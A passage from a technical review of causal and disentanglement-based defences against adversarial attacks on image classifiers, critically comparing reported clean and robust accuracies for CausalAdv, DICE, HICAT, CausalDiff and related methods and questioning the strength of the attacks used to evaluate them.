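The terms in square brackets are meant to align the two distributions, so that style has the same relation to the label on attacked images as on clean ones. When $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both zero, the formula reduces to plain adversarial training. CausalAdv-M adds only the bracketed terms. CausalAdv-T also replaces the label in the first term with the network's own prediction, and without the bracketed terms it becomes TRADES. Comparing CausalAdv-M with plain adversarial training, and CausalAdv-T with TRADES, therefore isolates the effect of the bracketed terms.

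The bracket rewards the encoder for putting label information into the style directions and keeping it there under attack, rather than for removing style from the model. If style were independent of the label, $g$ could do no better than guess. CausalAdv is easier to understand as adversarial training with two classifiers on one encoder, and a second training signal of this kind could help without any causal explanation.

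Raising $\lambda$, the weight on the bracketed term, from 0.2 to 2 on CIFAR-10 lowered CausalAdv-T's clean accuracy from 81.72% to 74.42% and its robust accuracy under PGD from 54.06% to 52.07%.

### Mixing backgrounds, or keeping some of them

DICE (Ren et al., 2022) uses a mask to separate the part of an image that should cause the label from a confounder, a part that only correlates with the label. It stores confounders from many training images and combines them with the causal parts of other images. For example, a cow appears with sand as well as with pasture, which imitates an intervention on the background. DICE also trains on adversarial examples.

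If the mixing works perfectly, the background no longer predicts the label, so the classifier loses whatever accuracy the pasture provided on ordinary photographs. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this loss of accuracy before they designed HICAT.

The HICAT paper used a segmentation model called SAM to cut the objects out of 50 images from each ImageNet class, then measured how accuracy changed without the background. Accuracy fell slightly or rose for some classes, but it fell more for a substantial share of them. Snow, for instance, helps a network to recognise a snowplow. The same group's earlier method, DHAT, suppresses all background. On one snowplow picture, confidence in the correct label was 70.4% with DHAT and 90.4% with HICAT.

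Snow doesn't make a vehicle a snowplow, so a strictly causal representation would leave it out. But snow helps predict the label, so leaving it out lowers accuracy, as leaving out the effect did in the linear example. The survey may overstate this loss, because its cut-outs show objects on an empty background, which is rare in training images.

HICAT builds on inverse adversarial examples, which are images perturbed so that the network becomes more confident in the correct label. An older method, UIAT, uses the network's scores on these images as targets for its scores on attacked images. Luo and colleagues found that the extra confidence came partly from the background. The stronger the inverse perturbation, the more the regions that influenced the answer overlapped with the background. HICAT therefore corrects the targets in several steps:

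- A frozen ResNet-18 produces a heat map of the regions that matter most for its answer, and a threshold turns the map into a mask for the object.
- Random noise replaces the object, which leaves a background-only image $x_B$.
- A second frozen network compares its confidence in the correct label on the whole image and on $x_B$. The result is a score $b$ between $-1$ and $1$, and a small network learns to predict it directly from the image, so that later steps can use the prediction $\hat b$.
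- Training subtracts part of the background's class scores $z_B$ from the scores $z$ of the inverse example, and uses the result as the target for the attacked image.
- A further term rewards scores that point in a different direction from the background's scores.

Written compactly, with $p$ as the confidence in the correct label and $\xi$ as a small constant, the score and the corrected target are

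$$b = \frac{p(x)-p(x_B)}{|p(x)-p(x_B)|+\xi}, \qquad z^* = z - \frac{1-\hat b}{2}\,z_B$$

Suppose the score for "ship" is 6 on the inverse example and 2 on its background alone. If $\hat b$ is 0.6, training subtracts a fifth of the background score, so the target is 5.6. If $\hat b$ is $-1$, training subtracts the whole background score, so the target is 4.

The score $b$ is a poor measure of whether the background helps. Because the same difference appears in its numerator and denominator, $b$ is close to 1 whenever the network is clearly more confident on the whole image than on the background alone. If removing the ship lowers confidence from 0.9 to 0.8, $b$ is nearly 1, just as it is for a drop to 0.1, even though in the first case the network is almost as confident from the sea alone. A direct test would remove the background and keep the object, as the ImageNet survey did.

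HICAT's selective subtraction nevertheless gave the best results on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10:

| Share of the background's scores that training subtracts | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (UIAT) | 82.94 | 52.17 |
| Half, for every image | 83.51 | 52.99 |
| All, for every image (DHAT) | 83.95 | 53.10 |
| Estimated for each class | 84.62 | 53.73 |
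| Estimated for each image (HICAT) | 85.92 | 54.56 |

Luo and colleagues argue that suppressing every background inevitably discards useful features. The last three rows fit that argument, since HICAT, which subtracts backgrounds selectively, has higher clean accuracy than DHAT, which subtracts them all. But DHAT also has higher clean accuracy than UIAT, which subtracts nothing, so there is no sign of a net loss from full suppression, though other differences between UIAT and DHAT may hide one. The order is the same on ImageNet, where clean accuracy was 62.64% for UIAT, 65.90% for DHAT and 67.12% for HICAT.

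Replacing HICAT's heat maps with better masks from SAM raised its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.92% to 87.42% and its robust accuracy from 54.56% to 56.10%. This supports the idea that separating the object from the background matters, but the masks also add information from SAM's own training images.

Here, "causal alignment" means keeping background that predicts the label. HICAT is more accurate than DHAT but less causal by the definition of a causal representation used so far.

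### The gain at equal robustness

In Hou and Liu's experiments, one point of clean accuracy trades for roughly one point of robust accuracy, so the sum of the changes in the two estimates the gain in clean accuracy at equal robustness. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second.

| Method | Network | Attack | Parent method (%) | With the causal component (%) | Estimated clean gain (points) |
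|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv-M | ResNet-18 | PGD, 20 steps | 83.56 / 51.92 | 80.42 / 54.44 | −0.6 |
| CausalAdv-T | ResNet-18 | PGD, 20 steps | 81.39 / 53.64 | 81.22 / 54.55 | 0.7 |
| CausalAdv-M | WideResNet-34-10 | AutoAttack | 86.63 / 49.58 | 85.24 / 51.56 | 0.6 |
| CausalAdv-T | WideResNet-34-10 | AutoAttack | 84.32 / 52.46 | 84.19 / 54.09 | 1.5 |
| HICAT | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 78.10 / 48.21 | 79.28 / 50.25 | 3.2 |

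The parent method is plain adversarial training for CausalAdv-M, TRADES for CausalAdv-T, and the training loss with every HICAT component switched off for HICAT. The gain cannot be computed for CAMA or DICE, because neither CAMA's comparison with discriminative networks nor the later AutoAttack tests include an adversarially trained network of the same architecture.

CausalAdv usually gains robustness by losing clean accuracy. With $\lambda = 0.2$ on a ResNet-18, CausalAdv-M lost 1.39 points of clean accuracy and gained 1.36 points of robust accuracy, as a change in the perturbation budget would do. With the same weight, CausalAdv-T beat TRADES by 0.33 points of clean accuracy and 0.42 points of robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy varies by about 0.3 points between runs, so that improvement could be chance. Zhang, Gong and colleagues also don't specify which checkpoints they tested, so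 the two AutoAttack rows are based on the assumption that they used the ones with the best robust accuracy.

The largest improvement appears when training runs to the end. Plain adversarial training then overfits, and its robust accuracy under PGD drops from 51.92% at its best checkpoint to 46.38%, while CausalAdv-M ends at 51.82%. But stopping plain training at its best checkpoint gives nearly the same result without a causal component, since clean accuracy there is 83.56%, compared with 83.72% for CausalAdv-M at the end of training.

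HICAT's estimated gain of 3.2 points would be substantial, but its baseline looks weak. Wang and Liu's ResNet-18, trained with plain adversarial training, had 82.92% clean and 46.74% robust accuracy. These add up to 129.7, compared with 126.3 for HICAT's baseline and 129.5 for HICAT itself. If clean and robust accuracy count equally, HICAT on this network is therefore no better than plain adversarial training in another laboratory. Results can differ greatly between laboratories, so this comparison only gives a reason to doubt the gain.

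Chance may also account for some of the gain. In HICAT's ablation, turning on the background estimator without either of the two terms that use it raised clean accuracy by 0.52 points and robust accuracy by 0.49, although under the method's equations this should change nothing. The estimator contributed a similar amount, 0.2 to 0.6 points, when used with each term, and Luo and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs.

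A WideResNet-28-10 trained with HICAT and 200,000 generated images had 90.61% clean accuracy and 61.32% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. An earlier model of the same architecture by Gowal and colleagues, trained with 100 million generated images, had 87.37% and 61.38%. HICAT's clean accuracy was therefore 3.2 points higher at almost equal robustness, with far fewer generated images. But the training recipes differ, and the images may too. Luo and colleagues cite Wang, Pang and colleagues for their images, and images from that group's newer diffusion model improved plain adversarial training without HICAT. The best WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench from plain adversarial training used 20 million generated images and is about 1.6 points more accurate than the HICAT model on clean images and 6.4 points more accurate under attack. Nobody has published HICAT results with that many images, so we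 don't know whether its advantage would last.

### AutoAttack tests by a rival group

Three of the designs have also been tested by researchers who didn't invent them. In *CausalDiff*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran AutoAttack on CausalAdv, DICE and CAMA to compare them with their own causal model, which scored well above all three. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. The test did not include HICAT, which did not exist yet.

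| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 (%) | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv-T | 83.71 | 8.76 | 21.95 |
| CausalAdv-M | 70.22 | 24.36 | 49.10 |
| DICE | 82.85 | 37.51 | 41.58 |
| CAMA | 32.19 | 3.38 | 5.53 |
| Plain adversarial training with generated images | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 |

Comparing the causal models with the last row is unfair to them, because generated images alone raise both accuracies considerably. Plain adversarial training without generated images is a fairer comparison. In Zhang, Gong and colleagues' experiments, it gave a WideResNet-34-10 a robust accuracy of 49.58% under AutoAttack, and every causal model in the table is at least 12 points lower.

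The new results for CausalAdv contradict the original study. Zhang, Gong and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 54.09% for CausalAdv-T and 51.56% for CausalAdv-M, also under AutoAttack at 8/255. The new figures are 45 and 27 points lower, respectively. Clean accuracy is also 15 points lower for CausalAdv-M, but nearly the same for CausalAdv-T. The networks may have differed. The original AutoAttack results are for a WideResNet-34-10, whereas Zhang, Chen and colleagues list both a WRN-34-10 and a WRN-76-10 and don't make clear which one each causal model used. However, a different width or depth would hardly explain a 45-point gap.

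The attack seems to have worked, because Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured 70.90% robust accuracy for the plain model with generated images, close to the 70.69% that Wang, Pang and colleagues originally reported. More likely, something went wrong in training or running the causal models. CausalAdv-T adds a loss term to TRADES, and in the original study that term changed robust accuracy by less than two points. The term would have to destroy nearly all the robustness that TRADES provides to bring robust accuracy down to 8.76%. A group that wants to show the strength of its own model also has less reason to tune competing models carefully.

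The same study's results for StAdv, an attack that moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values, raise similar doubts. StAdv reduced the plain model's accuracy from 93.36% to 2.93%, but DICE's only from 82.85% to 82.46%. DICE may resist such distortions, or the attack may not have run properly on it. The sample sizes apparently differed as well. The study mentions 512 random test images, and the plain model's scores all correspond to a whole number of images out of 512, but most of the causal models' scores don't.

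CAMA's result on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence about robustness, because a classifier with 32% clean accuracy on ten classes has mostly failed to learn the task and has little accuracy for an attack to remove. CAMA classifies an image by how well its decoder can account for it, and a plain variational autoencoder models colour photographs poorly. The low accuracy may therefore come more from the generator than from the causal graph.

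Zhang, Gong and colleagues have published their code, so running AutoAttack on their original weights would show whether the 54.09% is correct. Until someone does this, CausalAdv's robust accuracy could be anywhere between 9% and 54%, based on the two studies. If the original figures are right, its clean accuracy is about 1.5 percentage points higher than that of TRADES.

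## What does separating causal factors with a diffusion model gain?

On CIFAR-10, CausalDiff has a much higher reported robust accuracy than adversarial training, but its clean accuracy is three points lower. Separating the causal factors explains only a small part of the reported robustness. Most of it comes from adjusting the image and its latent code at test time. Other defences that do this have lost much or all of their robust accuracy when researchers attacked them with accurate gradients, and nobody seems to have published such an attack on CausalDiff.

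### Two factors and a diffusion model

Zhang, Chen and colleagues presented CausalDiff in 2024 as an alternative to adversarial training. It trains without attacked images. They assume that two hidden factors, $s$ and $z$, produce an image $x$. $s$ determines the label $y$, and $z$ holds everything else needed to draw the image, such as the colour of a horse's coat. An encoder estimates both factors from the image, and a classifier predicts the label from $s$ alone.

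A diffusion model ties the factors to the image. Training adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the image, in an amount set by a step number $t$, and a network $\epsilon_\theta$ predicts that noise from the noisy image $x_t$. In CausalDiff the network also receives $s$ and $z$, so it predicts the noise better when the two factors describe the image well. Training minimises the average of

$$\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,s,z)-\epsilon\|^2 \;+\; \gamma\,\mathrm{CE}(s,y) \;+\; \eta\, I(S;Z) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(s,z|x)\,\|\,q(s,z)\big)$$

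The first term is the error in the predicted noise, and the second is the ordinary classification loss. The third, the separation term, estimates how much information $s$ and $z$ share. A small network predicts $s$ from $z$, and the term is large if the network predicts $s$ much better from the $z$ of the same image than from the $z$ of another. The term's weight $\eta$ is only 0.00001, because the diffusion model failed to train with larger weights. The fourth term is an information bottleneck, which pulls the codes towards a fixed distribution $q$, such as a standard normal.

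This objective does not distinguish a cause of the label from a feature that merely correlates with it. Suppose most photographs of cows show a pasture. If $z$ encodes the pasture, then $z$ and $s$ both carry information about the label, and the separation term penalises the overlap. If $s$ encodes the pasture, this penalty does not arise, and the classifier can use the pasture to predict the label. The objective therefore favours encoding the pasture in $s$, together with the cow. The causal graph excludes this case by assuming that $s$ and $z$ are independent, but cows and pastures are correlated in the photographs.

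### Classification by search

To classify an image, CausalDiff goes through three stages:

- Purification adjusts the pixels in five steps so that the diffusion model, working without $s$ and $z$, predicts added noise more accurately. This makes the image more probable under the model. It uses only the 50 lowest noise levels, because stronger noise would drown out the perturbation.
- Factor inference starts from the encoder's estimates of $s$ and $z$ and adjusts them in ten steps, so that the diffusion model can account better for the purified image.
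- The classifier predicts the label from the adjusted $s$.

Ideally, a perturbation will either disappear in the first stage or end up in $z$, leaving $s$ unchanged. The search takes about 5 seconds per image on a graphics processor, compared with 0.011 seconds for an ordinary WideResNet-70-16.

### A test on artificial data

Zhang, Chen and colleagues first tried the idea on 2,000 artificial examples that fit their assumptions exactly. Each example has eight random numbers for $s$ and eight for $z$. A random matrix mixes all sixteen into the input, and the label depends on whether a weighted sum of the numbers in $s$ is above the median.

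The experiment compared an ordinary classifier with two causal models that infer a latent code at test time. One causal model uses a single code to produce both the input and the label, and the other separates $s$ from $z$. The ordinary classifier had the highest clean accuracy, and the causal model with separation had slightly lower clean accuracy than the one without. Under a 100-step PGD attack, the ordinary classifier's robust accuracy fell to 0% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1.2. At a budget of 6.4, robust accuracy was still 61.4% for the causal model without separation and 71.8% for the one with it.

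The causal model gained most of its robustness without separating the factors. The smallest $\ell_\infty$ change that flipped a correct answer was 0.38 for the ordinary classifier, 5.30 for the causal model without separation and 6.28 with it.

A budget of 6.4 also looks too large for these results to be right. The scale of the mixing matrix isn't given, but if its entries are standard normal, each input value has a standard deviation of about 4. For most examples, an attacker with that budget could then change the input into the exact input that an equally likely $s$ with the opposite label would produce. A classifier that is accurate on ordinary inputs would give the opposite label, which counts as a successful attack. Even a model that recovered $s$ perfectly should therefore have low robust accuracy.

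PGD probably missed some attacks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues list two step sizes for the artificial data, 2/255 and 0.05. In 100 steps, these can move an input value by at most 0.78 and 5, respectively, so an attack that starts at the original input could not use its full budget with either step size.

### Results on photographs and traffic signs

The comparison below includes RDC, a classifier that also uses a diffusion model at test time but does not separate causal factors. It purifies the image, then picks the label that most helps the diffusion model predict the noise. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. All robust accuracies are those Zhang, Chen and colleagues report for AutoAttack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

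| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CausalDiff | 90.23 | 83.01 |
| | RDC | 89.85 | 75.67 |
| | Adversarial training with generated images | 93.36 | 70.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | CausalDiff | 65.62 | 56.25 |
| | RDC | 80.47 | 53.12 |
| | Adversarial training with generated images | 75.22 | 42.67 |
| GTSRB | CausalDiff | 97.85 | 80.86 |
| | Best adversarially trained model | 92.58 | 74.78 |

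On CIFAR-10, CausalDiff has 3.1 points lower clean accuracy than adversarial training and 12.1 points higher robust accuracy. If a point of robust accuracy counts the same as a point of clean accuracy, as assumed for the other causal classifiers, the net gain is equivalent to about nine points of clean accuracy, far more than CausalAdv or HICAT gained. But this advantage depends on the robust accuracy figure being correct, and would disappear if the true figure were 74%.

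CausalDiff compares less favourably on CIFAR-100, where its clean accuracy is 9.6 points below that of adversarial training and 14.8 points below that of RDC. RDC, a diffusion classifier without causal factors, is only 3.1 points less robust than CausalDiff, so it offers the better combination of clean accuracy and robustness on this dataset. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute CausalDiff's low clean accuracy to having too few training images to learn the two factors and to using an older diffusion model than RDC does.

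GTSRB is the only dataset on which CausalDiff beats adversarial training on both measures. Its gain of 5.3 points in clean accuracy is the strongest evidence in its favour, because clean accuracy doesn't depend on the strength of any attack. But we can't tell whether the causal factors are responsible for the gain, because Zhang, Chen and colleagues report each stage's contribution only for CIFAR-10.

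CausalDiff's test sets were small. Its CIFAR-10 figures all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 512, the sample size mentioned for GTSRB. With 512 images, a robust accuracy of 83% has a standard error of 1.7 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 86%, which is narrow enough to distinguish CausalDiff from adversarial training.

The CIFAR-100 figures for CausalDiff and RDC all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 128, which suggests an even smaller sample. CausalDiff's lead over RDC in robust accuracy would then be four images, and each figure would have a standard error of more than four percentage points.

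### What each stage contributes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested parts of CausalDiff separately on CIFAR-10.

| Version | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 (%) | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and classifier, no search | 91.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Factor inference without purification | 91.21 | 69.14 | 84.96 |
| Purification with an ordinary classifier | 83.20 | 74.61 | 75.59 |
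| Full CausalDiff | 90.23 | 83.01 | 86.33 |

The first row is the most informative about causal representations. Its classifier uses the same kind of separated code $s$ as the full model, but takes it directly from the encoder, and AutoAttack fools it every time. Separating the supposed causes from everything else in a latent code therefore gives no protection by itself, because an attacker can still change the encoder's estimate of the causes.

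The separation term adds comparatively little. Without purification, Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 65.04% with the term's weight set to zero and 69.14% at the best weight they tried, a difference of 21 images out of 512. If the two tests used different samples, the standard error of that difference would be 2.9 points, so it could be due to chance. A comparison on the same images would be more precise, but choosing the best of several weights tends to exaggerate the gain.

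The causal part seems to help clean accuracy after purification. On purified images, an ordinary classifier reached 83.20%, while factor inference reached 90.23%. Purification removes some detail that an ordinary classifier needs, and CausalDiff apparently loses less accuracy as a result. Testing the encoder alone on purified images would show whether the search over $s$ and $z$ is necessary for this gain, but that comparison is missing.

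The jump from 0% to 69.14% is hard to explain. Factor inference starts at the encoder's estimates and takes ten steps with a learning rate of 0.00001. Unless the gradients are enormous, the final $s$ is almost identical to the encoder's, and the classifier should make almost the same mistakes. Clean accuracy changed by only 0.8 points, which fits this reading. Images that fool the encoder should then also fool the version with factor inference, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues don't report testing this. If those images do fool it, most of the 69% reflects a weak attack.

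### Why searches at test time are hard to attack properly

CausalDiff's purification and factor inference both draw fresh random noise at every step, so a gradient that an attacker computes on one run may not help on the next. Attackers usually handle this by averaging the gradient over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) showed that measured robustness can depend heavily on the choice of attack. It studied DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack but 46.84% under PGD with gradients averaged over 20 runs. A drop of that size would more than erase CausalDiff's advantage over adversarial training.

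Lee and Kim approximated the gradient by using fewer denoising steps. Later tests computed it through the whole process and gave closely matching results. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% for DiffPure, and Du, Hill and Cai (2026) found 45.69% in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. The original DiffPure study had reported 70.64% using a cruder approximation.

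A search that uses gradients raises a further difficulty. One step of such a search changes a code or image $u$ to

$$u_{k+1} = u_k - \rho\,\nabla L(u_k), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial u_{k+1}}{\partial u_k} = I - \rho\,\nabla^2 L(u_k)$$

where $L$ is the loss that the search lowers and $\rho$ its step size. To know how a change in the input affects the final answer, the attacker needs the second derivatives in the last term. Common software leaves them out by default. The attack then runs without an error message but treats each correction as fixed, although the correction depends on the perturbation.

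Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, found this problem in CLIPure, a defence that five of CausalDiff's six authors published in 2025. CLIPure purifies an image by a similar search in the latent space of CLIP, a model that links images and text. When they included the second derivatives, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of both versions of CLIPure to 0%. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025), in *DiffBreak*, found the same omission in the tests of MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the diffusion model.

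| Defence (CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255) | Earlier robust accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy in the re-test (%) | Main change to the attack | Re-test by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 63.60 | 46.84 | PGD averaged over runs replaces AutoAttack | Lee and Kim |
| GDMP | 75.59 | 24.06 | Gradients pass through a shortened purifier | Lee and Kim |
| MimicDiffusion | 92.67 | 25.78 | Second derivatives, majority vote | Kassis and colleagues |
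| CLIPure, cosine version | 91.1 | 0.0 | Second derivatives | Wesego and Rooshenas |
| CLIPure, diffusion version | 88.0 | 0.0 | Second derivatives | Wesego and Rooshenas |

GDMP is a purifier that uses the input to guide the removal of noise. Its earlier figure comes from BPDA, an attack that avoids differentiating through the purifier, usually by assuming that the purifier returns its input unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this approximation works reasonably well for simple filters but not for diffusion models, which alter even clean images considerably. CausalDiff's highest score against an 8/255 attack, 88.48%, also comes from BPDA, so it adds little to the AutoAttack result.

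The measured robustness of a randomised defence also depends on how many times each attacked image is tested. If an image has a 5% chance of fooling the defence on each run, a single test will usually count it as safe, but an attacker who submits it ten times has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) criticises single tests for this reason. In Kassis and colleagues' experiments, DiffPure had 39.45% robust accuracy when the majority of ten runs decided the label, but 17.19% when one wrong answer in ten counted as a failure.

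An evaluation can also overstate an attack's success. Du and colleagues point out that an attack that stops at the first wrong answer may have succeeded only because of a lucky random draw, so they save the attacked images and test them again with many fresh runs.

Much of purifiers' apparent robustness comes from their randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes that random draws help these defences evade attacks, and that the defences have little ability to remove the perturbation. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), researchers still disagree about how robustness tests should treat this randomness.

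### How strong was the attack on CausalDiff?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues say they passed gradients through all three stages, which is better practice than relying on BPDA, but they don't say whether these gradients included the second derivatives. They used the four-part version of AutoAttack and mention averaging over random runs only for BPDA. Square, its gradient-free part, is too weak to establish by itself whether the defence is robust, as the MID defence showed.

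CausalDiff's results against StAdv, the pixel-shifting attack that barely affected DICE, raise the same doubt, that the attack may have received useless gradients. StAdv lowered CausalDiff's accuracy from 90.23% to 89.84%, a difference of two images out of 512, and did not change the 91.21% clean accuracy of the version without purification.

RobustBench would not list CausalDiff in any case, because CausalDiff uses both randomness and optimisation at test time. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* explains that the leaderboard excludes defences that use either, because tailored attacks often break them and testing them properly takes a lot of computation. So the 83.01% is best read as an upper limit on CausalDiff's robust accuracy, apart from sampling error.

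CLIPure's failure doesn't mean that CausalDiff must also fail. Wesego and Rooshenas stress that defences of this kind can work. They tested several on 128 images with AutoAttack, averaging over random runs and passing gradients through the complete search. Their own method had 91.01% clean and 87.50% robust accuracy, and their earlier method, AAOpt, had 89.06% and 85.54%. Both combine a diffusion model of clean images with a learned model of typical perturbations.

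These results also need confirmation from another group. If they hold, they weaken the causal explanation even in the case most favourable to CausalDiff, because both methods reach about the same clean and robust accuracy as CausalDiff without separating causal factors.

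## Does a more disentangled representation make a model more robust?

A more disentangled representation probably doesn't make a model more robust by itself. Among four causal image classifiers, those that better separate causal from other information tend to lose less accuracy under attack, but much of that link comes from one design that never trained on attacked images. Experiments that deliberately separate a representation mostly use weak attacks or change several things at once. There is better evidence for the reverse effect, since robust training seems to produce representations that are easier to break down into separate features.

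### Measuring disentanglement

When researchers know the true factors behind each image, as in a simulation, they can check whether each factor has its own coordinate in the latent code. The SAP score does this by measuring how well each coordinate predicts a factor, then subtracting the second-best result from the best. Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling*, propose a score that needs only correlations:

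$$\text{LDS} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\max_l |\mathrm{corr}(u_j, z_l)|}{\sum_l |\mathrm{corr}(u_j, z_l)|}$$

Here $u_j$ is one of $d$ true factors and $z_l$ is one coordinate of the code. If a galaxy's radius has correlations of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 with three coordinates, it contributes 0.75. If the three correlations are equal, it contributes 1/3. Both scores can miss one kind of entanglement. If a single coordinate mixes radius with brightness, and no other coordinate correlates with either, both factors still get the maximum LDS score.

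Ordinary photographs come without a list of true factors. For these, Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023), in *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness*, compare the two codes that a causal classifier produces: a causal signal $C$, which should describe the object, and a confounder signal $S$, which should hold the background, lighting and so on. They use distance correlation. For every pair of images, it takes the distance between their causal codes and the distance between their confounder codes. After centring, these form two tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, and

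$$\mathrm{DC}(C,S) = \frac{\mathrm{dCov}(C,S)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{dCov}(C,C)\,\mathrm{dCov}(S,S)}}, \qquad \mathrm{dCov}(C,S) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}B_{ij}}$$

DC is high when images that are far apart in one code also tend to be far apart in the other. It is zero only when the two codes are independent, so Ness and colleagues use $1-\mathrm{DC}(C,S)$ to measure how separate the codes are.

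A second measure is how much of the image a code retains. One decoder network is trained to rebuild the image from the code, and another to rebuild it from a blank input. If the error from the blank input is twice the error from the code, the code scores $1 - 1/2 = 0.5$.

Neither measure shows whether the causal code represents causes. Swapping the two codes would not change their separation, and a confounder code of random noise would be perfectly separated from any causal code.

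### Why images alone are not enough

Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that no method can learn disentangled representations from unlabelled data without built-in assumptions, as Ness and colleagues recount. A simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose two independent standard normal factors, size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$, produce a set of images. Now define

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

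These are also independent standard normal variables, and a decoder that first undoes the mixing produces the same images from them. A learner therefore can't determine from the images whether to use $z$, which separates size from brightness, or $u$, which mixes them.

Something else has to determine the choice, such as labels, the network's architecture or the loss function. Causal classifiers are trained with class labels, but these only help the network find features that predict the class, which in a picture of a cow may include the pasture as well as the cow.

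The example also shows a limit on what disentangling can do for robustness. For any predictor on $z$, a predictor on $u$ can undo the mixing and then apply the same function, so the two models give identical answers on every image, attacked or not. The same holds for any reversible change of code. Disentangling can therefore help against input attacks only if it leads training to a different predictor, perhaps one that ignores the background coordinates, or if the encoder discards information. Latent attacks are a partial exception, because rotating the code changes which perturbations an $\ell_\infty$ budget allows, although it doesn't affect an $\ell_2$ budget.

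### Four causal classifiers and seven attacks

Ness and colleagues trained CAMA, CausalAdv, DICE and CaaM on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CaaM was designed to recognise objects in unusual surroundings. It computes a mask with values between 0 and 1, then multiplies the image features by the mask to get the causal signal and by one minus the mask to get the confounder signal.

All the designs except CAMA used a ResNet-18. CausalAdv and DICE trained on 10-step PGD attacks at 8/255. CaaM and CAMA did not train on attacked images, although CAMA's training included images shifted sideways.

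Four of the seven attacks were PGD, run with 20 and 40 steps at both an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0. One was FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, at a budget of 8/255. The other two were CW, which searches for a small change that flips the model's answer, run with 20 and 40 steps at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0. The table gives the average accuracy over all seven attacks, and the drop is clean accuracy minus that average.

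| Dataset | Model | Separation | Clean accuracy (%) | Average accuracy under attack (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CAMA | 0.916 | 95.6 | 81.8 | 13.8 |
| | CaaM | 0.016 | 99.6 | 18.3 | 81.3 |
| | CausalAdv | 0.715 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 1.9 |
| | DICE | 0.743 | 99.1 | 97.0 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CAMA | 0.930 | 35.1 | 23.3 | 11.8 |
| | CaaM | 0.064 | 83.6 | 4.5 | 79.1 |
| | CausalAdv | 0.845 | 80.5 | 45.4 | 35.1 |
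| | DICE | 0.332 | 79.3 | 39.7 | 39.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | CAMA | 0.905 | 15.2 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| | CaaM | 0.315 | 54.7 | 1.7 | 53.0 |
| | CausalAdv | 0.896 | 52.4 | 23.7 | 28.7 |
| | DICE | 0.196 | 52.1 | 22.3 | 29.8 |

Across the twelve networks, greater separation was correlated with a smaller drop (correlation magnitude 0.82, p = 0.001). Ness and colleagues call this strong evidence that causally disentangled representations help robustness. But separation was not significantly correlated with either accuracy under attack (0.43) or clean accuracy (−0.28).

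The results differ because the drop in accuracy makes inaccurate models look more robust. A network can't lose more accuracy than it has, and one that gives the same answer for every image has a drop of zero. On CIFAR-10, CAMA's drop is less than a third of DICE's, but DICE classifies a larger share of attacked images correctly (39.7%) than CAMA does of clean images (35.1%). Dividing the drop by the clean accuracy only partly corrects for this. The network that always gives the same answer still scores zero, and CAMA still looks more robust than DICE, losing 33.6% of its accuracy compared with 49.9%.

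### What remains without CaaM

CaaM has the least separation and by far the largest drops, but these likely have separate explanations. It had no adversarial training, so the attacks were bound to hurt it badly. Its two signals are complementary shares of the same features, so they can easily stay correlated.

The published tables are detailed enough to recalculate the correlations without the three CaaM networks, which the study does not do. With all twelve networks, the correlation between separation and the drop in accuracy is −0.82, as published. Without the CaaM networks, it is −0.48 (n = 9, p about 0.2), or −0.36 if the drop is measured relative to clean accuracy. Excluding them also lowers the correlation between separation and accuracy under attack from 0.43 to 0.10.

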